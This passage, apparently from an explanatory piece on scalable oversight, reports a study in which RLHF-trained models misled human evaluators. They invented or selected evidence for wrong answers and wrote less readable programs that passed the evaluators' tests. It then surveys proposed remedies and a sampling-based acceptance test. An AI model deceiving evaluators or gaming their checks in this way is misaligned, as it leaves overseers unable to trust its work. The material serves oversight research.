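| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

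A team that relied on these evaluators would have approved all three policies, although correctness barely rose in any of them. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, they accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and evaluators with more time would probably make fewer mistakes. But more capable systems also produce work that takes longer to check.

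Later work proposes changing either what evaluators see or what the reward model is trained on. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators judge a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, so they don't have to predict the consequences themselves, but the simulation must then be accurate. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that in some cases the reward model should be trained on only what the evaluator saw. If the model is also given the hidden parts of the behaviour, it may learn to reward things that the evaluator never approved.

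Accurate judgements during training may still not be enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Unless something else in training favours honesty, it may produce a system that predicts what the evaluator would say instead of reporting the truth, since both approaches give the same answers until the evaluator makes a mistake.

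Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy judgements from a partial view with a few laborious ones from a full view. In an acceptance test, the team could randomly sample the new policy's responses and investigate everything the system did to produce each one. If the team fully investigates 100 responses and finds no hidden failures, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the policy's responses to prompts of that kind contain one.
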